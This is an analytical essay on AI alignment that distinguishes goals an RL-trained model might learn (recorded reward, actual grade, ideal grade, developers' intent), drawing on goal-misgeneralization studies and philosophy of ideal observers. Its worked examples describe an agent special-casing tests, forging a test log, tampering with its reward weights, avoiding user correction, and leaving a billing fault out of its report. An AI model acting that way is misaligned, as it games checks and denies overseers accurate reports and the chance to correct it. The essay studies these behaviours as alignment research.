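# Aiming at what an ideal, fully informed grader would reward

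## How reward training leaves an AI's goal open

AI alignment is the field that studies how to get AI systems to pursue what their developers intend. Much of it concerns the difference between the behaviour that training rewards and the goal that the trained system ends up with. Developers can observe and score behaviour, but they have to infer the goal, and several different goals can produce the same well-scored behaviour.

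### Reinforcement learning and its graders

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task and a grader scores what it did. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs, so that actions that led to a high score become more likely in similar situations. This loop repeats many times, but no step writes a goal into the model. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes a simple case in which the algorithm strengthens actions in proportion to their reward, along with whatever patterns inside the network contributed to those actions.

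An episode is one attempt, from the start of the task to the end of the scoring. Brown and Young (2026) use simple episodes in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent starts in a small maze that contains one object, and the episode ends when it reaches the object or after 200 steps. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the object and loses 0.1 for every other move, so its total is 0.6 if it arrives on its fifth move and 0.1 if it arrives on its tenth. Over many mazes, the agent learns to take quicker routes.

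For a language model, an episode might be a coding problem or a conversation, and the grader varies with the task. Sometimes people rate the answers. More often, a reward model, a second network that has learned to predict people's ratings, scores them instead. Another AI may judge answers against written principles, as in Constitutional AI. An automatic test can grade tasks with checkable results. Developers also combine these methods. For example, the coding agent's reward in *The behavioral selection model* is the number of tests it passes plus a score from a reward model. Here, "grader" means any of these, and "rubric" means the standard that developers tell a grader to apply.

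### What it means to say that a model has a goal

Researchers who write about an AI's goals are mostly describing its behaviour rather than its inner life. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) calls a model's behaviour consistent with a goal, in a given setting, if the behaviour can be viewed as performing the corresponding task well. The model doesn't have to represent the goal internally or desire it. The idea comes from Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which explains a thing's behaviour by treating it as an agent with beliefs and aims.

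Saying that a model has a goal is therefore a prediction about its behaviour. If a model has goal X, it will tend to take the action X calls for in a new situation, even if that action is unfamiliar. In situations just like the old ones, ascribing a goal adds little, because a record of past behaviour would predict the model's actions equally well.

*The behavioral selection model* acknowledges that any AI can be described as a collection of small urges, each for exactly the action it takes in some context. A goal is therefore worth ascribing only if it predicts more behaviour than was used to infer it. Brown and Young offer a fair test of this. They trained 108 agents, each on one object of a certain colour and shape or on two such objects in succession, and then placed them in mazes with two objects at once. There were 24 possible objects and hence 276 pairings. If an agent has something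 like stable preferences, a single score for each object should predict which of any two it reaches more often. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairings predicted the direction correctly in 89.73% of the remaining ones, compared with about half for guessing. The agents chose fairly consistently even though training had never rewarded a choice between two objects.

"Goal" in this sense also covers rules and habits. *What goals will AIs have*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, lists goals that future AIs might have. A reader objected that an AI pursuing some outcome is very different from one that follows a virtue such as honesty. The reply was that "traits" or "principles" might have been the better word.

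### The coin at the end of the level

The standard demonstration that rewards leave the goal open uses CoinRun, a simple platform game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The character starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. Only the coin brings a reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on such levels and then tested them on levels where the coin was in a random place. The agents could still get past enemies and obstacles, but they ran to the right-hand end and generally ignored the coin.

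Controls make it unlikely that the agents had even a weak interest in the coins they picked up on the way. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends could plausibly explain the difference. An illustration in the replication shows the agent jumping up and down forever with the coin to its left. Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible and found that their agent's rewards barely changed.

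The reward was specified correctly, since the AI received it only for getting the coin. But on the training levels, "get the coin" and "go right" required the same moves and earned the same score, so the score could not favour either. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) treats a model as a mixture of several ways of behaving. Reinforcement learning should amplify the components that earn the most on the training tasks and suppress those that earn less. If two components earn the same reward on those tasks, the reward gives no basis for choosing between them, however differently they would act elsewhere.

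Shah and colleagues also have an example small enough to work by hand. An assistant books flights for a user called Alice, and it learns from her past choices instead of from rewards, though the logic is the same. It looks for weights on price, number of stops and night travel that would explain what she chose. Her real weights are −1, −5 and −3: she dislikes all three, stops most of all. A rival set, +1, −5 and +2, would mean that she likes expensive flights and likes to fly at night. These are the flights on offer in one of her past choices, with the score that each set of weights gives them:

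| Flight | Alice's real weights | Rival weights |
|---|---|---|
| Price 7, non-stop, night (her choice) | −10 | 9 |
| Price 4, one stop, night | −12 | 1 |
| Price 8, one stop, day | −13 | 3 |

Both sets of weights rank Alice's actual choice first in each of the two recorded cases. Now suppose the next list has two non-stop flights, a day flight at price 4 and a night flight at price 8. Alice's real weights give them scores of −4 and −11, so she would take the day flight. The rival weights give them scores of 4 and 10, so an assistant using those weights would book the night flight.

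When several goals would earn the same score in training, something other than the score must determine which one the AI learns. Langosco and colleagues suggest that a network often learns a substitute goal because it picks up that goal's features more easily, or because the goal gives more frequent signs of progress. It is hard to predict which features a network will pick up more easily. When their maze agent, trained on a yellow line, had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, itchose the gem 89% of the time, favouring colour over shape. Brown and Young's maze agents tended to favour shape over colour. They also found that an agent's preference for features from its first stage of training survived a second stage with a different object, and that when the two objects shared a feature, swapping the order of the stages could change the final preferences considerably. These are tiny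 networks that process images, so we probably can't infer anything about language models from their particular biases. The dependence on training history may well carry over, though, since developers also train language models in stages.

More varied training helps an AI learn the intended goal. In Langosco and colleagues' experiments, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour. Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position across the last fifth of the level during training, and their agent then went for coins anywhere. But a new training case separates two goals only if they call for different actions and the action that fits the intended goal scores higher. In a platform game, the developer can create such a case by moving the coin. If the rival goals concern the grader's judgment, the developer needs cases that the grader gets wrong,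 and must still score them correctly.

### When the model knows about the grader

A CoinRun agent receives only the picture of the level. A large language model is also trained on text about AI companies, training methods and graders, so it could learn a wider range of goals. It might become intent-following, choosing actions because its developers meant it to take them, or reward-seeking, choosing actions because it believes the actual grading process rewards them.

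Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) give an example of reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. A version of an OpenAI model from late in training receives a request for a random odd number, alongside an apparently stray block of data showing a grader that rewards even numbers. The model reasons that it should produce an even number and answers 4. Their definition of reward-seeking leaves open whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes the classic reward-seeker as wanting high reward on the current episode. Reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the developers did not want, is different from reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model can learn to skip difficult tests out of habit,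 without thinking about a grader.

Reward-seeking requires some situational awareness. The AI has to know that it is an AI in training and have some idea of how the grading works. Situational awareness also includes knowing whether it is currently being trained, tested or put to real use. *The behavioral selection model* predicts that capable AIs will have the general knowledge but suggests they may struggle to tell which of these situations they are in. Some models already show the general knowledge. Højmark and colleagues list several leading models that, at some point in training, reasoned explicitly about what the grader wanted without being prompted to.

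An intent-following AI and a reward-seeking one may produce identical work as long as the grader is watching and its scores match what the developers want. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* argues that motives matter because very similar behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes once the AI is in use.

### A list of candidates

The March 2025 list by Kokotajlo and colleagues shows how wide the range of possible goals is. It concerns "Agent-3", an imagined AI of about 2027 that works mostly on AI research. Automatic checks and other AIs do almost all of the grading, and a written statement of principles, the Spec, matters for only a small portion of the training tasks. The setup resembles one by Ajeya Cotra, who uses "the training game" to mean making behaviour look as good as possible to graders, whatever they intended. Kokotajlo (2025) revised the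 list a month later in *AI Goals Forecast*, adding the chances that he and two colleagues, Thomas and Eli, assign to each kind of goal being prominent in Agent-3's behaviour. Several kinds can be prominent at once, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| What Agent-3 aims at | Kokotajlo | Thomas | Eli |
|---|---|---|---|
| The written specification | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| What the developers intended | 15% | 30% | 40% |
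| A distorted version of either | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Reward or reinforcement | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Proxies, or generally useful things such as resources | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Something else | 50% | 90% | 50% |

Three people considering the same imagined AI put the chance of reward-seeking at 50%, 5% and 20%. These are guesses, as Kokotajlo says himself, and their disagreement is probably the most informative thing about them.

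The entries differ in how the AI would act when they conflict. An AI that aims at the written specification follows the document even where its writers would have wanted something else, and even where a careless grader would reward breaking it. One that aims at the developers' intentions does what they wanted even where the document differs. Proxies are another case of the coin problem. Kokotajlo imagines an AI that played thousands of video games early in training and now gets distracted from its work by any score counter it could push up. All three forecasters also put at least 80% on a mixture, in which the AI pursues one goal in some circumstances and a different one in others.

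Two remarks in *AI Goals Forecast* suggest a goal that it does not list separately. Under reinforcement, Kokotajlo includes an AI that does what the training process would reinforce if it were still running, rather than trying to get reinforced as such. In an appendix, he gives "hypothetical approval" as an example of a principle, which asks whether someone else would have approved of an action if they had known the situation. He does not predict that training would instil this principle, but it combines naturally with the first idea. An AI trained on grades might come to choose the actions that its grader would score highest if the grader were fully informed and reasoned well. We will call that score the ideal grade, and the aim of getting it the ideal-grader goal.

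If a coding task includes a faulty test that only wrong code can pass, a reward-seeking AI writes the wrong code. An AI with the ideal-grader goal considers how a grader who knew about the fault would score the work, so it writes correct code and lets the test fail. That sounds like what the developers wanted, but it is unclear exactly what the goal is, since "fully informed" and "reasoned well" could mean many things. It is also unclear how an AI with this goal would behave, especially where no grader will ever look, and whether training would produce such an AI, since it would lose some reward on every faulty test.

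## Four goals that can earn the same reward, and where they part

When a coding task contains a faulty test, the ideal-grader goal and intent-following lead to the same code, but on other tasks they can lead to different results. Separating four possible meanings of "a good score" helps show when this happens.

### The four targets

Take some action *a* that an AI could choose, such as submitting a particular piece of code. Four numbers describe how well it does:

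- R(a), the recorded reward, is the number that training actually uses to update the AI's weights, after any error, revision or tampering.
- G(a), the actual grade, is the score that the real grader gives, or would give, on what it can see when nobody tampers.
- G*(a), the ideal grade, is the score that the same grader would give under the same rubric if it were fully informed and reasoned well.
- I(a), the intended value, is how well the action fits what the developers meant the AI to do.

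An AI rarely knows these numbers in advance, so it has to work with expected values. The expected value E[X(a)] is the average of X(a) over everything the AI thinks might happen, weighted by probability. The goal that goes with a target X is then:

choose the action *a* with the highest E[X(a)].

This is intent-following when the target is I, the ideal-grader goal when it is G*, and a form of reward-seeking when it is R or G. This is an idealisation. *The behavioral selection model* defines a motivation more loosely, as something that favours actions the AI believes will lead to X, and allows for motivations that only tend towards more X than usual.

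Work on reward-seeking often treats R and G as one thing. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, breaks the scoring of an episode into stages. Sensors or logs record the AI's behaviour, an evaluation turns this record into a reward, and a computer stores the reward and uses it to update the weights. During training, success at one stage usually means success at the others. For example, if the sensor data suggest that a robot is making coffee well, the reward tends to be high. Carlsmith therefore groups the stages together, but warns that AIs that care about different stages might behave very differently in new situations. One might manipulate sensor readings, while another might alter numbers in a database.

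R is the number the training algorithm uses, which is not always the number in the logs. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a hypothetical AI that wants R to be high and finds a bug that lets it overwrite R. The AI would use the bug even if its code failed the tests and the logs showed a low reward. Conversely, an AI could raise the logged reward without affecting training.

An AI that aims at G has no reason to use either trick. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* proposes deliberately giving AIs roughly this kind of goal, so that flawed training strengthens a fairly harmless wish for a high score instead of something worse. The proposal defines the score as what the scoring function would assign to the AI's output, rather than as a stored number. Similarly, a student whose teacher mistakenly records too low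 a grade can still take pride in having done everything the teacher was looking for.

The student's case also shows how easy it is to confuse G and G*. Suppose the teacher overlooks a serious error in the essay. The teacher would still give it a high grade, so the student's G is high. But the essay lacks something the teacher was looking for, and a teacher who noticed the error would have given it a lower grade. A student who would be disappointed to learn that the teacher missed the error cares about G*.

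Here, an "ideal" grader has better information and reasoning but uses the same rubric. The ideal grade therefore differs from what Carlsmith calls the "specified goal", which is roughly whatever the reward process would reward across many hypothetical situations. If the process always rewards getting gold coins, the specified goal is to get gold coins. Carlsmith admits that the concept isn't very clean, and it becomes hard to apply when the grader makes systematic mistakes. If a grader never notices code that cheats on tests, it is unclear whether the specified goal is to write working code or to pass the tests. A fully informed grader would notice the cheating, so the ideal grade depends on which of these the rubric asks for.

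Intended value includes what developers want but the rubric omits. Kokotajlo compares a written specification to a legal code. Even at a thousand pages, it would have gaps and unintended consequences, and developers might deliberately leave out intentions that would look bad in writing. But intentions are harder to define than a document, since hundreds of employees may work on one AI and want different things from it. I is therefore probably the least well defined of the four targets, and R, a number in a computer's memory, is the best defined.

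All four numbers agree for every action if the grader sees everything relevant and judges it well, the rubric covers what the developers meant, and nobody tampers with the scoring. The four goals can lead to the same action under much weaker conditions, because an AI's choice depends only on which action scores highest by its goal. If the same action scores highest on R, G, G* and I, an AI with any of the four goals will take it and earn the same reward. Training on such tasks can't distinguish the goals, just as it couldn't distinguish "get the coin" from "go right".

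### A coding agent with four options

Here is an invented case in which all four goals part. A coding agent has to fix a bug in a billing program. The program comes with a set of tests, one of which is faulty because it expects the wrong total. The grader is another AI, which reads a log of the test results and looks quickly through the code. Its rubric tells it to score only the quality of the code. The developers want the bug fixed and nothing else changed. The agent can do one of four things:

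- A: fix the bug properly and let the faulty test fail.
- B: special-case the tests, which means writing code that recognises the test inputs and returns the answers the tests expect, without fixing the bug.
- C: leave the bug alone and edit the test log so that every test seems to have passed.
- D: fix the bug properly, let the faulty test fail, and also rewrite neighbouring code that nobody asked it to touch.

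The scores below are invented too, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Action | R | G | G* | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: proper fix | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| B: special-cased tests | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| C: edited test log | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| D: fix plus unrequested rewrite | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

An AI that aims at recorded reward picks C, because the grader believes the false log and gives the code full marks. The table assumes that the edit always works. Suppose instead that, with probability *p*, someone restores the true log before the grader reads it, in which case C earns only 0.5. The expected reward for C is then 1.0 × (1 − *p*) + 0.5 × *p*, or 1 − 0.5*p*, which is less than the 0.9 for special-casing when *p* is above 0.2. An AI that aims at R might therefore leave the log alone only because the edit is too risky.

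An AI that aims at the actual grade picks B, special-casing, which gets 0.9 because the tests really do pass and the grader doesn't notice how. Editing the log doesn't help, because G is the score the grader would give after reading the true log, and the unfixed program would get 0.5. The proper fix gets only 0.6, since the grader sees a failed test and doesn't know the test is wrong. The rewrite in D fails the same test but gains 0.1 for tidier code.

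The ideal-grader goal leads to D. A fully informed grader knows that one of the tests is wrong and recognises the special-casing, so it gives the honest fixes high scores and the other two actions almost nothing. The rubric counts only code quality, and D leaves the program with more good code than A does, so D gets 1.0 and A gets 0.9.

An intent-following AI picks A. D is worth only 0.4 to the developers because they would have to review its unrequested changes, which might also break something that used to work. A gets 0.9 rather than 1.0 because, say, they would also have liked a note about the faulty test.

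### Tampering, ignorance and an incomplete rubric

In the table, recorded reward and actual grade differ only for C, because of tampering. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two forms of tampering. An agent can change the function that computes its reward, or it can corrupt the information that function receives. Editing the test log is the second form.

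They illustrate the first form with an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. At each step, its reward is:

*w*₁ × (diamonds in the goal area) + *w*₂ × (rocks in the goal area).

The designers want diamonds and not rocks, so the intended weights are *w*₁ = +1 and *w*₂ = −1. But the program starts by rewarding rocks instead. If the agent visits the user's square, the user corrects the weights. The agent can also flip either weight itself by standing on a particular square. An agent that maximises the reward it receives will set both weights to +1 and collect both diamonds and rocks. With one diamond and one rock in the goal area, it receives 1 + 1 = 2 at each step, whereas the intended weights would give 1 − 1 = 0.

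One remedy Everitt and colleagues discuss is to make the agent judge future outcomes by its current reward function. This is close to aiming at G, and the agent no longer gains by rewriting the function to give more reward. But it will still act on any mistakes already in the function. One version of this agent foresees that a correction would change its later behavior, so it avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks. An AI that aims at the actual grade can therefore have an incentive to protect a bad grader.

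Whether something counts as tampering depends on what the developers take for granted. Everitt and colleagues define reward function tampering relative to conditions the user assumes will hold, such as the agent leaving the code alone. They also exclude "gaming", in which the agent exploits the scoring rules without interfering with them. On this view, special-casing the tests is gaming, because the tests run as designed and the grader reads an accurate log. One could draw the line elsewhere, but that would change the values of G.

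The actual and ideal grades differ for all four actions because of the grader's ignorance, which here includes any failure to reason well from what it knows. Ignorance lowers the grades of A and D by 0.3 each and raises B's by 0.8, so it makes good work look worse as well as making bad work look better. It can affect grades for conversation as well as code. Carlsmith borrows an example from Kelsey Piper, in which someone asks an AI whether it wants to help humans. The AI could give a warm yes, or it could say that it wants various things, some of which might not help humans and some of which it can't put into human words. Even if the second answer were true, a human rater would plausibly prefer the warm yes, while a grader who knew the truth would prefer the second answer if the rubric rewards honesty.

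The ideal grade differs from intended value because the rubric leaves something out. More information doesn't fix this. A grader could know that nobody wanted the neighbouring code rewritten and still give D full marks, because it was told to score only code quality. A rubric can also be vague. Kokotajlo asks whether a white lie counts as dishonest, and whether a statement that is literally true but misleading does. Until someone settles how to read "be honest", even a fully informed grader has no single correct score to give.

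The developers in the example could close these gaps one at a time:

1. They lock the test log. C now earns only 0.5, and an AI that wants recorded reward switches to special-casing.
2. They tell the grader about the faulty test and make it check the code thoroughly. Actual grades now equal ideal grades, so the AIs that want R and G both switch to D.
3. They add a penalty for unrequested changes to the rubric. All four AIs now choose A.

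The ideal-grader AI picks D until the last step. If the developers had repaired only the rubric, it would have switched to A immediately, while the AIs that want R and G would have kept choosing C and B, respectively. If an AI had the ideal-grader goal, the developers could worry less about a hurried grader and more about what they had asked the grader to score.

The gaps aren't always easy to separate. A false test log works only by misleading the grader, so a grader with independent access to the test results could avoid being misled even if the log stayed unlocked. But if an AI can change the stored number after the grader has finished, a better-informed grader makes no difference to R.

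### Wanting the grade or learning from it

An AI might think about how an ideal grader would score its work without wanting the score for its own sake. Carlsmith compares AIs that play the training game to engineers at a widget factory who try to get good performance reviews instead of simply trying to make good widgets. To extend the comparison, suppose Ann wants a good review. Ben wants to make good widgets, and regards a good review as a sign that he has made them. Clara wants to make what the company had in mind. When her instructions are unclear, she asks herself what her manager would say about the finished widget, because this helps her work out what the company wants.

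The three engineers would often make the same widget. In the coding example, an AI like Ann has the ideal-grader goal, meaning it wants the ideal grade itself. An AI like Ben wants good code, and a high grade is evidence of that. Both would pick D. But if the developers changed the rubric to reward short code regardless of quality, only the AI like Ann would start writing short code.

An AI like Clara uses the imagined grade as a guide to the developers' intentions. It might also pick D if it had no sign that the developers would mind. If it then learned that they don't want the neighbouring code touched, and the rubric stayed the same, it would have a reason to pick A. The other two AIs would still pick D, because this doesn't change the ideal grade of any action.

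Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, give a formal account of how to use a reward as a guide. They treat the reward function as an observation about what its designer wants, which an AI should interpret in light of the situations the designer had in mind. A designer may think only of certain kinds of terrain when writing a robot's reward, for instance, and the robot may later meet others. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) sets out the inference. Call the reward that the designer wrote *r̃* and the one that captures what the designer wants *r**. The key assumption is that a designer is likely to choose *r̃* if an agent that optimises it in the training environment does well according to *r** . Bayes' rule then gives:

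P(*r** | *r̃*) ∝ P(*r̃* | *r**) × P(*r**).

The AI starts with a view of what the designer probably wants, then gives more weight to goals that would have made this reward function sensible to write.

Suppose the developers in our example wrote their rubric for short exercises with no neighbouring code. Scoring code quality would have worked equally well on those exercises whether or not the developers minded unrequested rewrites. P(*r̃* | *r**) is then the same in both cases, so the missing rule about rewrites is no evidence that they don't mind, and the AI has to rely on what it believed before.

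The numbers in the table show how much this matters. Let *q* be the probability, in the AI's view, that the developers care about nothing except what the rubric covers. If they do care only about that, D is worth 1.0 to them, and if they mind the rewrite, it is worth 0.4. A is worth 0.9 either way. D has the higher expected value only if:

*q* + 0.4 × (1 − *q*) > 0.9,

which requires *q* to be more than 5/6, or about 83%. An AI that uses the ideal grade as a guide should therefore pick A unless it is quite sure that the rubric is complete. One that wants the ideal grade for itself picks D whatever *q* is.

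Using grades as a guide also removes most of the reason to forge them. Everitt and colleagues describe "direct learning" agents, which try to optimise the intended reward and treat the user's feedback as data about it. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, such an agent goes to a trustworthy user as soon as possible to find out what to collect, and it doesn't update on feedback from sources it knows are unreliable. Given certain assumptions, its only reason to influence the feedback is to make it more informative. But Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent might forcefully interrogate its user to learn more. The agent will also draw the wrong conclusions if its designers gave it an inaccurate model of how the feedback relates to what the user wants.

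The same kind of mistake can make an intent-following AI look like a reward-seeker. *Fitness-Seekers* describes an AI that thinks of itself as a helpful assistant but has learned in training to believe that users want whatever gets rewarded. *The behavioral selection model* suggests that if an AI loses reward for not hardcoding the answer to a faulty test, training might teach it to believe that the developers want hardcoded answers, rather than to want them itself. In the coding example, such an AI would pick B and sincerely believe it was the intended choice. Something like this may already occur, since the spillway proposal mentions runs in which OpenAI's o3 model seems to have rationalised its reward hacking as what the user intended.

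A single choice is therefore weak evidence about an AI's goal, because it also depends on what the AI believes. Højmark and colleagues faced this problem when they designed their test for reward-seeking. A model that adopts a coding style after learning that its grader prefers it may have inferred that the user prefers it too. They therefore taught models that the grader wanted one style and that someone else, such as the user or the developer, wanted the opposite. The equivalent test for the ideal-grader goal would make it clear to an AI that even a perfect grader applying the rubric would reward something its developers don't want. If the AI then does what the developers want, it was probably following their intent all along and using the imagined grade as a guide to it.

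## What "ideal" and "fully informed" can mean

Testing for the ideal-grader goal requires working out what a perfect grader would reward. This is hard because there are several ways to improve a grader, and different improvements can lead to different scores for the same action. Philosophers have faced this problem in theories that explain what is right, or what is good for a person, by how someone better informed would react.

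### Observers, informed desires and advisers

Roderick Firth's 1952 theory of moral judgments holds, roughly, that an action is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. A summary hosted by EPFL, a Swiss university, lists the observer's six traits: knowledge of all nonmoral facts, "omnipercipience" (roughly, the ability to imagine all of them vividly), disinterestedness, dispassionateness, consistency, and normality in every other respect. The restriction to nonmoral facts keeps the definition from being circular, as it would be if the observer already knew which actions were right. The definition of an ideal grader needs a similar restriction, because it would be empty if being fully informed included knowing the correct grade.

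Richard Brandt (1979) started from a person's own desires. In Velleman's (1988) description, a desire is rational for Brandt if the person would have it after repeatedly and vividly representing to themselves all the relevant information that could affect it. Brandt called this procedure cognitive psychotherapy, and took "good" to mean "rational to desire". *Brandt's Search* explains that the procedure relies on reflection alone and excludes prestige, evaluative language, rewards, punishments and artificially induced feelings, because any of these could bring in values from outside.

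Peter Railton (1986) separated the person who judges from the person whose good is in question. On his account, your good is what you would want yourself to want or pursue if you considered your present situation while fully and vividly informed and free of errors in reasoning (quoted in Robertson 2003, *Internalism, (Super)fragile Reasons, and the Conditional Fallacy*). The informed self advises the actual one.

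The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008) also lists faultless deliberation from one's existing motives, practical rationality and ideal virtue among the conditions philosophers have proposed.

### What changes when a grader improves

Consider facts about an action and its effects. Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian forerunner of these theories, wanted the judge to foresee all the consequences of every option, whereas Brandt asked only for the available information. Suppose an AI has to move a company's customer records to a new database. It can spend several hours making a backup first, or skip the backup and have a 95% chance that nothing goes wrong. The rubric asks how well the AI handled the move. A grader with the information available beforehand gives the careful move 0.9 and the gamble 0.2, however the gamble turns out. A grader who knows the outcome also gives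 the careful move 0.9, but gives the gamble 1.0 if it works and 0 if it fails. The gamble's expected grade is then:

0.95 × 1.0 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95.

An AI that aims at the better-informed grade skips the backup, partly because the scale can't go below 0 to reflect how bad it would be to lose the records. But limiting the grader to available information also creates a problem. Don Loeb, whom Gwern quotes in the LessWrong post *Against utilitarianism*, objected that tying a person's good to the science of their day makes it implausibly relative.

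How vividly a grader imagines a situation can change its score, even when the facts it knows stay the same. Suppose a rubric covers accuracy, clarity and tact, and a letter gives a patient a serious diagnosis in its second line. A grader may know this and still score the letter highly because it is accurate and clear. If the grader imagined opening the letter as the patient, it might give a lower score.

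More time to reason can change a verdict too. A grader with every line of a long proof in front of it might give the proof full marks after an hour, find a false step after a month, and see after a year that a short argument repairs the step. We could define the ideal grade as the score the grader eventually settles on, but it may never settle on one. Gwern points out that some questions about programs are uncomputable, so no procedure answers them in every case, and that a judge of whole lives could face such questions. He doesn't think this defeats full-information theories in particular, because it would count equally against an agent with almost any ethical system. Still, if a grader works by computation, there are questions it can't answer even with unlimited time.

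Removing bias often improves a grader's judgments. A grader who gives extra marks for confident prose will prefer a wrong answer stated firmly to a correct one with suitable doubts, and without that bias would prefer the correct one. But if one eulogy is moving and slightly disorganised and another is tidy and flat, an ordinary grader prefers the moving one, while a grader as dispassionate as Firth's observer might prefer the tidy one, although the developers wanted a eulogy that would move people. Full information can also conflict with freedom from manipulation. If an AI attaches a clever essay on why its work deserves full marks, a fully informed grader knows the essay's arguments. Brandt's procedure would remove the essay's evaluative language and leave its factual claims, which could still mislead by what they omit.

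The ideal grade, as defined earlier, keeps the grader's values fixed. This is difficult because, as Brandt's theory shows, vivid information can change what a person wants. A grader who enjoys veal might give full marks to a good veal recipe, then learn in detail how farmers raise the calves and prefer an answer that suggests mushrooms. Another grader might learn the same details and remain indifferent, but wish to be kinder. The veal recipe keeps its high score if we idealize only the second grader's information, but scores lower if we also give that grader the values it wishes it had.

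Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (2004) deliberately idealizes values. An AI would act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were, insofar as their wishes would then agree. Whether they would agree is disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts Michael Smith's view with Richard Joyce's. Smith is optimistic that fully informed people would converge on the same desires once they had resolved their inner conflicts, while Joyce thinks the result depends on the desires they started with. If Joyce is right, the ideal grade depends on who the grader is.

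The grader might also be free to revise the rubric. In the billing example, a grader who could revise it to suit the developers' purposes would rank the plain fix above the one with the unrequested rewrite. But suppose the program charges a legal late fee that the grader considers unfair. A grader free to revise the rubric according to its own values could give every working version of the program a low score, which would make the grade a moral judgment on the whole task.

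### The informed grader who doesn't need the report

Giving a grader more information can remove what made an action useful. Overlooking this can lead to what Shope (1978) called the conditional fallacy, the mistake of defining a fact by what would happen under some condition without noticing that the condition would itself change the fact.

Suppose we say that a person has a reason to do something if and only if they would be motivated to do it when fully informed and fully rational. Robertson gives the example of someone who lacks a piece of information and so may have a good reason to go to the library. If they were fully informed, they would have nothing to look up and no motivation to go, so the definition falsely implies that they have no reason to go now.

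Something similar can happen with grades. An AI working on the billing program discovers that the program has been charging some customers twice, which its overseer doesn't know. The AI can mention the fault in its final message or leave it out. The rubric rewards messages that are useful to the reader and takes off marks for length.

Let *v* be what the report is worth to a reader who doesn't know about the fault, *c* the cost of reading it, and *k* the probability that the reader already knows. Mentioning the fault then changes the expected grade by:

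(1 − *k*) × *v* − *c*.

Say that *v* is 0.5 and *c* is 0.1. There are two ways to bring in a fully informed grader:

- On the replacement reading, the grader takes the overseer's place and scores the message as its reader. This reader knows about the fault already, so *k* is 1 and the report changes the grade by −0.1.
- On the adviser reading, the grader judges what message the real overseer should receive. The overseer doesn't know about the fault, so *k* is 0 and the report adds 0.4.

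An AI with the replacement version of the goal leaves out the fault because the reader it imagines has no use for the report, not because it wants to deceive anyone. An AI with the adviser version mentions the fault, and would do so even if it were unsure what the overseer knew, as long as *k* was below 0.8.

The problem extends to most of what an AI does for people who know less than it does. Comments in code, warnings and records of what the AI tried would look like padding to a reader who knew everything. So would a request for permission, if the imagined grader already knew that the action was safe. People rely on these to supervise an AI, so the replacement reading could make an AI much harder to oversee even if the AI imagined every grade accurately.

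Better reasoning can have the same effect as better information. Robertson imagines Emma, who has a brain condition that prevents her from reasoning soundly. A pill would cure her, but it would cause endless pain to anyone who can already reason soundly. Emma has a reason to take it, though a version of her that reasoned well would refuse. The equivalent for an AI might be a checklist that protects a tired overseer from mistakes. A grader who never makes mistakes wouldn't need it, but an adviser would recommend it for the overseer.

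Philosophers turned to advisers partly to avoid this problem. David Sobel, whose argument Robertson discusses, calls a reason "fragile" if a person has it but their ideal adviser doesn't. He imagines a food that people are glad to have tasted once and never want to taste again. The adviser has tasted it, so has no reason to eat it, but would still recommend it to someone who hasn't. Johnson objects in *Reasons and Advice for the Practically Rational* (1997) that an account based on advice no longer captures the link between reasons and a person's own motivation. Tubert argues in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons* that it does. That dispute matters less here, because a grade doesn't have to motivate the grader.

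The adviser's role in the definition matters. *Internalism, Ideal Advisors and the Conditional Fallacy* (Hyun, 2015) examines Kate Manne's proposal that a person has a reason to do something only if they would be motivated to do it after an ideal adviser had reasoned with them. In one case, a man wants gin and holds a glass of petrol that he takes for gin. He has a reason to find out what is in the glass, but after a full conversation with the adviser he would already know, and would have no wish to investigate. Manne responds by considering a shorter conversation, which ends when the adviser has told him only that the glass doesn't contain what he thinks.

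Hyun replies that shorter conversations don't always help. A lonely and extremely introverted woman has a reason to phone an old friend, but even a brief talk with the adviser would exhaust her, and she would no longer want company. Defining the ideal grade as the one the overseer would give after a thorough briefing could fail similarly, because the briefing would reveal the double charges. The adviser has to judge from outside, without changing the real overseer. Even then, the adviser reading doesn't settle whether an AI should override an overseer who is mistaken.

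### Whether one judge can know enough

An ideal grader who judges from outside still needs the relevant knowledge. Having that knowledge seems possible in principle for a billing program. It is less clear that this is possible when a user asks an AI whether to have children or join a monastery, since the grader would have to know what each life would be like for that user. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, calls the full-information approach "unworkable" for such questions.

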